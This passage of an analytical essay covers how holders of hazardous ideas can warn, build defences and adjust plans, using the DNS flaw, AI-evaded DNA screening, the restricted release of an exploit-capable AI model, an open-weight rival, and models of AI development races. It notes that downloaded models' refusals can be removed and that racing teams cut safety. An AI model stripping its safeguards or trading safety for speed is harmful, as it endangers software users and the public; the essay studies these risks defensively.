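Consulting even a few people provides much of the benefit. Suppose a holder consults three people and issues a warning only if at least three of the four agree. If each has the same 10% error rate, the chance of a harmful warning falls from 10% to about 0.4%. If 20 holders all did this, the chance that at least one would issue a harmful warning would fall from 88% to about 7%. Consulting many more people would increase the risk of a leak, as in an embargo.

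Critch's pace suits an idea that nobody else is about to release. Joliot's team sent its count of neutrons to *Nature* a week after Weisskopf's cable, so anyone trying to stop a paper like that would have to consult all three people on the same day.

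## Building defences in the time left

Warnings can fail, and when hundreds of people could find an idea, the person who already has it may have no specific person to warn. She can still use the lead time, the period before others have or publish the idea, to make it less harmful when they do. How long she expects the lead time to last determines which defences are worth starting.

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An attacker could use it to forge the system's answers and send people to the wrong site. Many companies' products shared the flaw, so Kaminsky told a small group of experts, who met at Microsoft on 31 March to plan a repair. The companies released it together on 8 July. A forger now had to guess two random numbers instead of one, which raised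 the odds against a correct guess from about 65,000 to one to as much as four billion to one. Because the repair hampered many sorts of forgery, it didn't reveal which one Kaminsky had found.

Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he gave a talk on 6 August. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, who writes as Halvar Flake, published a nearly correct guess, and a security company that knew the details then posted them by mistake. Kaminsky had hoped for 29 days between the repair and the details, and he got 13. He reported that 86% of the people who tested their systems on his website in the first few days were vulnerable, and 52% about two weeks later. People who visit such a site probably install repairs sooner than others, so the vulnerable share of the whole internet was likely higher. But the secret had lasted through the 14 weeks before any repair was available, when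 the companies most needed it.

### Matching the defence to the time

A defence finished after a hazard is released can still be worth building, because the harm may continue for years. In an invented example, a hazard does 10 units of harm a month for 24 months after its release, until people replace the affected systems. The holder can build one of three defences, each of which works only once it is complete.

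| Defence | Time to complete | Share of harm prevented | Harm averted with 4 months' lead | Harm averted with 24 months' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out the most obvious attacks | 1 month | 20% | 48 | 48 |
| Repair the systems and get users to install the repair | 6 months | 50% | 110 | 120 |
| Redesign the systems | 36 months | 80% | 0 | 96 |

With four months of lead time, the repair arrives two months after the release and halves the harm in the remaining 22 months, which averts 110 units. The redesign arrives after the harm is over, and would help only if the lead time were longer than a year.

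Lead time matters more if most of the harm comes early. If all 240 units of harm came in the first month after release, a repair that was two months late would avert none of it, while the filter would still avert 48 units. Attacks on software often begin within days of publication, so software defenders have more reason to choose quick measures than people worried about a slow research programme.

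The holder rarely knows the lead time, which favours defences that do some good before they are finished. Suppose the lead time is equally likely to be two months or twelve. One plan removes 10% of the danger each month for ten months, and another removes all of it at the end of the ten months. By the time others release the idea, the gradual plan will have removed 60% of the danger on average, and the other plan 50%.

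### Repairing DNA screening before publication

In 2023 researchers at Microsoft began testing whether AI-designed proteins could get past the software that DNA companies use to check orders, a problem that SecureDNA's designers also expected. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues described the work in *Science* in October 2025. They used publicly available design tools to generate about 76,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, such as toxins. Each version had a different sequence but was meant to keep the original's function. The four screening programs they tested missed many of the altered sequences.

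The researchers told the programs' developers privately and worked with them on a fix before publishing, much as someone who finds a software flaw would. After the update, the programs caught about 97% of the versions that seemed most likely to work, on average. If the misses were independent, somebody who ordered ten such versions would still have a 26% chance of getting at least one through. But the company would almost certainly refuse at least one of the ten, and if it looked into that refusal, it could stop the rest of the order.

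These percentages depend on computer predictions of which proteins would work, because the team didn't make any of them. The fix protects only against orders placed with companies that screen and have installed it.

The team published its general findings but restricted the sequences and some of the code. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, checks who requests the material and why, and applies stricter conditions to the more sensitive parts. The people who could build the defence had the data from early on, unlike in the botulinum case.

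This defence was feasible in the time available because only a handful of developers had to change their software, and they could do so without rebuilding any equipment. It also helped that the researchers controlled when their own paper appeared, although the design tools were public, so another group could have run the same test and published on its own schedule.

### Withholding Claude Mythos Preview

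Kaminsky had one weakness to repair, as did Wittmann's team. In 2026 Anthropic had an AI model that could find thousands of weaknesses, so its lead time lasted until someone else had a comparable model. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic said it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It thought such models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that others would soon have similar abilities.

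It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Many of the partners own the code they were searching, so they could repair a flaw without having to convince another owner that it was real. The defence is also gradual, since each repaired flaw helps even if the programme has to stop early.

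By June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It expected many other AI companies to have models in the same class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. The lead time would then end between December 2026 and June 2027.

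### Whether there was a lead to use

If older models could already do what Mythos Preview does, attackers could use them to do it too, and withholding Mythos Preview would have gained very little time. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos Preview, which were often more expensive and harder to get.

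*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence and separated finding a flaw from building an exploit that uses it. Epoch combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploits, into a single index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models because they looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or from tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

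Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. Disclosures of serious flaws at 21 organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the partners had also received a lot of free computing, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws if as much money had been spent on running it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the tools the project had used before. Curl is one of the hardest programs in which to find new flaws, so this result doesn't show how well the model does on neglected code.

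Epoch concluded that the capabilities were not just hype. The newer model's advantage in finding flaws probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious, both of which save reviewers' time. Its lead was therefore larger in building exploits than in finding flaws. A patient attacker could already search for flaws with an older model while Anthropic withheld the newer one.

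### GLM 5.3 arrives early

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM 5.3, which it had trained to find software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would delay releasing the model's weights for two weeks while it tested its safety controls and gave selected security partners access. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that permits almost any use.

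This was less than three months after Anthropic's forecast and less than five months after Glasswing began. Anthropic later tested both models on flaws in browser engines. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 built a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. If both models made 410 independent attempts, the margin of error on that two-point difference is nearly five points, so the test can't show whether one model is better or the two are equal.

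Z.ai's own evidence was weaker. It reported that GLM 5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test in which models try to reproduce known flaws. But Epoch AI had already judged CyberGym essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as the faults in the test allow.

Anthropic's forecast was about many companies, so one early release doesn't refute it. But the first release mattered more to defenders, because attackers needed only one model they could download. Suppose ten companies will each reach a capability at a random time between 6 and 12 months from now. On average, the first will reach it after about six and a half months and the fifth after almost nine. So even an accurate forecast of when most rivals will catch up overstates how long defenders have.

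A planner relying on past trends would also have expected more time. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had recently been four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber skills. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, an open-weight model should have taken 11 to 14 months to match it. GLM 5.3 took less than half that time, at least on the browser test. Z.ai had trained for this particular skill, and planners get little warning of such targeted training from a general trend.

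The two-week delay was probably too short to repair much. Even Google's Chrome team typically takes more than a month to fix a flaw that an outsider reports. Two weeks might help a company install fixes it already has, but that is little time to write new ones.

### Why the measured gaps differ

Several groups have measured how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM 5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

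| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM 5.2 with closed models, on several cyber tests | About 4 months |
| CAISI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | GLM 5.3 with leading US models | About 4 months |
| AISI | Two open-weight models with earlier closed ones | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Lbath and colleagues | Open-weight and closed models, on cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |
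| Lbath and colleagues | Record scores on twelve security tests since 2024 | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | First documented success at finding real flaws without human help | About 10 months |

Part of the difference comes from the period covered. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, before it narrowed. An average going back to 2024 includes those slower years, while a test of the newest model doesn't.

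The last row, unlike the others, is based on documented successes on real software. To document one, somebody has to build tools around the model, run them, get the findings confirmed and publish the result. Lbath and colleagues therefore treat their ten months as an upper bound on how long the ability took to spread. When they required the findings to be as reliable as an expert's, the gap grew to nearly 14 months.

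The choice of test matters too. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 solved more of a set of hacking puzzles than Mythos Preview (70.5% against 65.6%) but scored lower on a test of building browser exploits (40.7% against 57.2%). GLM 5.2 scored 21.4% on the exploit test, so in June, two months before Z.ai announced GLM 5.3, an open-weight model still seemed far from matching Mythos Preview.

The length of the gap also depends on where you start counting. Some of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before April, and Anthropic had it earlier still, so counting from the public announcement gives a shorter gap than somebody inside the company would see.

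All these figures measure what the models can do, which may be more than their makers let the public do with them. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the US models, and NIST, its parent agency, describes the same method in a preliminary test of Kimi K3, another open-weight model. GLM 5.2 never refused on ten exploit-building tasks, and if it had, people who downloaded it could have removed its refusals.

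A defender should use the shortest credible gap, here about four months, to estimate when serious attackers might have the ability. The longer figures better indicate when many people will be using it. Planning for the average gap would leave the most important systems exposed to the earliest attackers.

### What the early access achieved

The best evidence on Glasswing's effects comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 study by Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London. Mosk compared 13 firms that had access with 267 Chinese firms, which could not join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025. He counted publicly disclosed flaws for six months before the launch and six months after. If the two groups' disclosures would otherwise have grown by the same proportion, any extra growth at the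 13 firms is the effect of access.

Disclosures at the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms. Disclosures had averaged 29 flaws per firm a month, and access added about 36 more. High-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The number of published flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about four per firm a month to 32.

Mosk checked whether the firms were just publishing a backlog. If they were, many of the newly published flaws would have been registered long before. Instead, the median time from registration to publication fell from 75 days to 22. He also repeated the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, and found no effect.

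The comparison with Chinese firms may exaggerate the benefit, because those firms are mostly much smaller, publish under different rules and had weaker AI tools. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase was only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. That comparison covers only the first two months, ending in May, because some of those firms may have gained access in June. Mosk also can't separate the model's effect from that of the free credits and management attention that came with it, so Epoch's question about spending remains open.

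### Whether it prevented attacks

Finding more flaws helps only if attackers would otherwise have used some of them. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by about 0.9 percentage points, or roughly two thirds, relative to Chinese firms.

However, attackers exploited about 6.5 of these firms' flaws from each month within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. Thirteen firms publishing 29 flaws each makes 377 a month, so 6.5 is about 1.7% of them. If the firms publish twice as many flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to about 0.9% even though nobody has prevented an attack. Mosk attributes the lower share to this dilution, and calls the fall "suggestive rather than established".

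The samples are also small. In the period Mosk studied, attackers exploited eight of the Chinese firms' flaws within three months of publication, compared with 59 of the Glasswing firms'. When he used the large non-Chinese firms as the comparison group instead, the one-month fall was no longer statistically significant, although the three-month fall was. His figures rule out a doubling of attacks on the Glasswing firms but not a moderate rise or fall.

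The evidence better supports the more modest claim that publishing so many extra flaws did not lead to a large wave of attacks. The extra flaws weren't obviously harmless, since a widely used system for predicting exploitation rated them about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones. However, the system's early ratings depend largely on how dangerous a flaw looks.

Any benefit from finding flaws before attackers do may take longer to appear. Attackers who used secret flaws between April and September had mostly prepared their attacks before the launch. The Glasswing firms also see only about four such cases a month, so even a large improvement would be hard to detect in half a year.

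### Flaws found but not fixed

The partners reported more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, but Mosk's estimate works out to only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough because about 50 organisations contributed to the larger figure and some flaws never get a public record. Still, the firms could find flaws much faster than they could deal with them, and GLM 5.3 arrived long before they could have worked through the list.

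Mosk found no sign that companies had become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported to them. But he could measure only flaws that somebody had fixed and published, so a growing number of unfixed ones would not appear in his results.

Open-source projects were further behind. Very few of the reports that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers had led to a fix by November. Another 1,871 went through an outside firm that reviewed them first, and Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 25% of those. Fix rates can also be low for reports that don't come from AI. Linux kernel maintainers fixed 26% of the reports from an older automated tool within 90 days, but projects that had built Google's automatic testing into their own work fixed 71% of its reports in the same time.

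These groups differ in many ways, including the severity and age of their flaws, but the pattern supports giving tools to people who can also fix the flaws. If a project has two volunteers, paying someone to write and check fixes may protect more people than sending another hundred reports.

Users then have to install the fix. According to research that Lbath and colleagues cite, a fix for programs on company computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of them. A flaw that a partner found and fixed on the first day of Glasswing could still have been unpatched on many computers when GLM 5.3 appeared. Automatic updates shorten this delay, and a company can set them up well within a four-month lead.

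Some of the most effective defences take much longer. On Google's Android system, mistakes in handling memory fell from 76% of flaws in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025, after programmers wrote more of the new code in languages that prevent such mistakes. Nobody could have started that work in April 2026 and finished before August. It is still worth starting, because it also protects against later models, whereas repairing individual flaws protects only against those flaws.

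### Who got the protection

Firms such as Huawei, Lenovo and Kaspersky could not join Glasswing, which also affected people outside China and Russia who use their products. The restriction makes sense if Anthropic feared that these firms would pass the model to hostile governments. But attackers can move from a well-defended product to a weaker one. If they did, the Glasswing firms would look safer while other firms' customers suffered more attacks. This shift would appear late in Mosk's data, because the first evidence of an attack on a Chinese product typically comes about 175 days after the flaw is published.

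Independent researchers may have spread some of the benefit to other firms. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. They also found more in Chinese code, although few researchers worked on it. Part of the decline in flaws reported in Glasswing firms' code may have begun before the launch.

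Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM 5.3 as a challenge to restricted access. The company argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, not just the partners of a few closed-model companies. Its release gave a capable model to attackers as well as those defenders. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by warning about open-weight models with strong cyber skills. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, since OpenAI sells access to closed models and Z.ai competes by giving its weights away.

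Anthropic had a commercial interest as well. Once the free credits ran out, it charged Glasswing participants $25 for every million tokens (chunks of text) they fed into the model and $125 for every million it produced. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how powerful it is. The findings of Epoch, CAISI and AISI therefore deserve more weight than Anthropic's own account of the model's abilities. This concern applies a little less to Anthropic's test of GLM 5.3, which showed that customers could download a model nearly as good as the one Anthropic was charging for.

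Lbath and colleagues conclude that restricting the most capable models delays the spread of these abilities "by months only". Those months can still be useful. If Mosk's estimate is right, the 13 firms published around 2,000 more flaws between the launch and the release of GLM 5.3 than they otherwise would have. But nobody knows how many of those flaws attackers would have found in that time.

As the lead runs out, the case for restricting access weakens. Giving another defender access risks a leak, but a leak does less harm once attackers can download something similar, and the defender still gains a useful tool. In October 2026, more than a month after GLM 5.3 became available for anyone to download, Anthropic widened its programme to let security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

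## Changing one's own plans without starting a race

Warnings and defences deal with what others might do with an idea. A holder who gets news of another party should also reconsider her own work, which she can publish, hold back, slow down, stop or speed up.

If others have already published everything a researcher knows about a hazard, holding back her own version protects almost nobody. If they have the idea but are keeping quiet, she should keep quiet too, because hers would still be the first publication. If her own project is dangerous, she may lose little except credit by slowing or stopping it. If she started the project only because she thought a rival was ahead, she has no reason to continue once she learns there is no rival.

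Speeding up is harder to justify. It brings the hazard closer whether or not the rival exists, and someone in a hurry is tempted to skip safety checks. And it helps only if being first protects somebody. A country with an atomic bomb can hope to deter an enemy who gets one later, but making the first mirror bacterium doesn't protect anyone from another one.

The other party may also be watching her, and its reactions can make her evidence less reliable. In the earlier example, groups pursuing a hazard were five times as likely to fall silent as other groups, so one group's silence raised her estimate that it was pursuing the hazard from 10% to 36%. Suppose she visibly speeds up first, and 40% of the groups not pursuing the hazard go quiet as a precaution. Silence is now only 1.25 times as likely from a group that is pursuing it, and should raise her estimate to just 12%. If she still raises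 it to 36%, she may be treating a reaction to her own speeding up as evidence that she needed to speed up.

### A model of two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race to build the first powerful AI. They think the model also fits other technologies where arriving first brings a large advantage. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

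Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Armstrong and his co-authors found it in three cases: teams know nobody's capability, including their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's.

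Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2. Team A's capability is 1.2 and Team B's is 1.

If the teams know nothing, both choose full safety, and A wins without any risk. A team that cut its safety level to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. But one win in ten would then end in disaster, so its chance of winning safely would fall to about 49%.

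If each team knows only its own capability, each sets its safety level at half that capability. A chooses a safety level of 0.6 and B chooses 0.5. A then wins with a score of 0.6 to B's 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

If both teams know both capabilities, A lowers its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead. A's score is then 1, which B could match only by giving up safety completely, and that would make disaster certain if B won. If A were more careful, B could overtake it and still have some chance of success. A therefore wins, but its win has an 80% chance of ending in disaster.

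Knowledge has the opposite effect when the teams are far apart in capability. If A's capability were 1.8 and B's were 0.4, A would accept a 10% risk knowing only its own. If it also knew B's, it would see that it could win with full safety.

The overall risk is an average over all the capabilities the two teams might have. These figures come from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
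|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row. Knowing both the rival's capability and one's own is more dangerous than knowing only one's own in three rows. It is safer in the first row, where enmity is moderate and taking risks matters more than skill.

The gap is widest in the last row, where skill matters most. When μ is at least 1 + *e*, the risk is (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) if teams know only their own capability, and *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) if they know both. Doubling μ cuts the first risk to a quarter but the second only to about half. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, and it then wins only if its rival is even weaker. Teams that know both capabilities take large risks whenever the two are close, which happens more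 often than both being weak.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the three risks rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity by building trust or sharing discoveries.

None of the three assumptions covers a holder who watches in secret, so that she knows about her rival but her rival doesn't know about her, but the example can be extended to this case. If A secretly learns B's capability, it knows that B's score will be 0.5, so it can raise its own safety level to almost 0.7 and still win. The risk falls from 40% to about 30%. If B secretly learns A's capability instead, it can cut its safety level to just under 0.4 and beat A, which raises the risk to about 60%. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk is 33%, the same as when neither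 team watches. In this model, the extra danger comes from both teams knowing, which is a reason for the holder not to advertise what she has learned.

### When the stronger team can lose

In a real race, the team with the higher score may be unlucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier model but let the team with the lower score win sometimes. If A's score is higher than B's by *d*, its chance of winning is

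1/(1 + exp(−*md*)).

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives A a 55% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear and the better-equipped team will almost certainly finish first.

In both models, enmity raises the risk, and teams that know nothing are at least as safe as teams that know only their own capability. The models also give the same strategies for teams that know both capabilities when the race is perfectly decisive. But Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck matters more, teams are safer knowing both capabilities than only their own. In the case they plot, with a maximum capability of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, which of these two conditions is more dangerous switches when *m* is about 6.

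Cutting safety gains a team little when luck decides much of the outcome. Two teams that know they are evenly matched respond to this quickly by becoming more careful. A weak team that doesn't know its rival's capability responds more slowly.

In a version of the model where the loser also runs dangerous tests, each team gains less from its own caution because the other can still cause a disaster. If enmity is 1, the teams know nothing, and both matter equally to overall safety, the safety level they choose can be half what it would be if only the winner mattered.

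Emery-Xu and his co-authors illustrate their results with historical cases. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly when the United States was close behind, and a race followed. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, and its rivals did not race to match it. These cases fit the model, but there is only one for each combination of what rivals know and how far apart they are, and other explanations are possible. Emery-Xu and his co-authors also think that physicists published fission results in 1939 because the race was not yet decisive, but Joliot's team also published to secure credit and because it disliked secrecy.

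*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper on racing between AI developers, summarises a more recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. Here, by contrast, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. This doesn't contradict the earlier models, because rivals who have agreed to go slowly need to be able to check on each other. Armstrong and his co-authors also warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

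Real people may be less careful than the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the faster, unsafe option even when the maximum risk to themselves was 90%. This suggests that fear of the consequences won't always keep people from racing, though a laboratory game can't show how governments or companies would behave when a real disaster is possible.

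### The German bomb and the Alsos mission

All these models assume that both sides are racing. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build an atomic bomb, grew partly out of the fear of a German bomb that had prompted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence from Germany and assumed that its physicists knew what the Americans knew. They largely did, but the German army had already lost interest in building a bomb.

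By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that German work on an atomic bomb was not making progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, would not rely on that conclusion. He wrote in January 1944 that the Allies first had to explain away both the reports that Germany had enough raw material and its scientists' early interest in the problem.

Groves's secrecy had also made the question harder to answer. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014), military intelligence could not be told about atomic energy, and so could not judge how far Germany had got. In late 1943, General George Marshall therefore proposed a separate mission with its own scientists, who would investigate all the main areas of military science "without disclosing our interest in any particular field". A cautious holder watches a broad category for the same reason. Groves was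 horrified to learn that somebody had named the mission Alsos, the Greek word for "groves", but he kept the name because changing it would have attracted attention.

The first evidence was indirect. Two Italian physicists guessed that Germany would need at least ten years, and Joliot, whom the mission questioned in Paris, thought the Germans had made little progress. In late November 1944, after studying captured documents, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in a reasonable time. Groves still had doubts until the Allies seized the remaining scientists and materials the following spring.

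The American project did not slow down. Alsos took on another purpose, keeping German scientists and uranium from the Soviet Union. In March 1945, at Groves's request, more than 600 bombers destroyed a German uranium plant that Soviet troops would have reached first.

### Why Rotblat left and others stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos to deter Hitler from using a bomb. According to OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, part of an official US history, the team's leader, James Chadwick, told him in November 1944 that the Germans were not working on one. Rotblat immediately asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

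Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, a set of extracts reprinted by the Nuclear Museum, he lists their reasons for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. Security officers made him promise not to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his example could not influence anyone else.

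Rotblat's motives may have been mixed. In *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), he cautioned that the personal matters he had omitted were not unimportant. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the argument of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out. Groves was worried about foreign scientists taking secrets home, and it suited Chadwick to remove people who weren't British from his team. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that some of Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with his account.

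It is therefore uncertain how far the news about Germany explains even this one departure. It is much clearer that the project outlasted the fear that had started it. By the end of 1944, it had money, factories, thousands of staff and a new target.

### The missile gap

The United States made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when many officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". One official estimate projected 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

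In April 1960 a working group of intelligence officers reported that it could find only one operational Soviet launch site. In September 1961, new information led officials to lower their estimate sharply, to 10 to 25 launchers (State Department, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later put the true number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about 40. By 1965 it had built more than 1,000.

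Bad estimates were only part of the cause. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that they contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blames the impression Soviet rocket and space successes had made on analysts, politicians and the public. The agency had a reason to play down its own part, but Sputnik was a real achievement and gave people some grounds for thinking the Soviets might build missiles quickly.

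In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield (2022) uses the mistaken fears of a German bomb and a missile gap to warn AI researchers against joining a race that may not exist. He estimates that American scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that the missile build-up came about five years early. These estimates are speculative, since nobody knows what the United States would have done without those fears. He thinks secrecy helped both mistakes go uncorrected, because it kept doubters away from the evidence and the decisions. He advises researchers to make sure that a rival is really racing, to be suspicious when people insist on secrecy, and to remember that scientists can refuse to take part.

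Readers of Belfield's post objected that he was judging with hindsight, since a Nazi bomb was possible in 1942 and waiting for proof could have been disastrous. Belfield agrees that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew. He is more troubled that neither programme slowed down when better information arrived.

Another reader pointed out that two chosen cases can't show whether people usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield accepts this too, and says he meant to tell a cautionary tale. People have also underestimated their rivals. The historian Houghton describes how American experts thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949. Belfield's two cases show that it is worth getting good information before starting a crash programme, and fresh information while it runs, but they don't justify a habit of assuming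 that rivals are behind.

### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 is an example of a holder changing its plans gradually as it learned about others. The company withheld the larger versions in February 2019, then released one with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Between releases of GPT-2, OpenAI looked for misuse and for other groups building similar models. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some developers of other models also adopted staged releases. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he would release his copy of the full model but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. Two students at Brown University released their copy in August.

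When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had found no strong evidence of misuse so far. This was reassuring only to the extent that the company could have detected misuse, and a careful propagandist would not have labelled text as machine-written. Others had also already made copies, so further delay would have protected fewer people.

The case shows that a company can watch its rivals and still take its time. But it was an easy case, because GPT-2 was not very dangerous and OpenAI lost little by waiting nine months.

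### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some AI companies now specify in their safety policies what they may do in response to a rival's behaviour. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases such a model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so these conditions may change.

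Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2024. If a rival crossed a danger threshold without adequate safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would acknowledge the risk and urge the US government to regulate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

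There is a reasonable case for such clauses. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, strict limits on a second one mostly inconvenience its honest users. A company that pauses alone may also let a less careful rival take the lead and lose its own influence over how the technology develops.

But if each company reasons that "others have already done it", together they can do a lot of harm. Suppose the first unsafe release does 100 units of harm and each later one adds 10. Each later company can argue that its contribution is small, yet ten later releases would double the total. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer only partly limits this, because the least careful company still sets the standard that the rest have to exceed.

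The condition about a significant lead resembles the model in which teams know each other's capabilities, where A's safety level fell to the size of its lead. A team that promises to pause only when it is ahead commits to caution when pausing would sacrifice little, but not when the race is close, which is when risk is highest in the model.

The two-team example also suggests that a firm promise can do good even if the company making it loses the race. If A, with a capability of 1.2, commits to full safety, its score is 0.2. B can then win with a safety level of almost 0.8, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 20%. A won't like losing, and the promise only helps if B believes it and cares about its own safety. If B is reckless, or would use the technology to harm others, A's restraint may make things worse.

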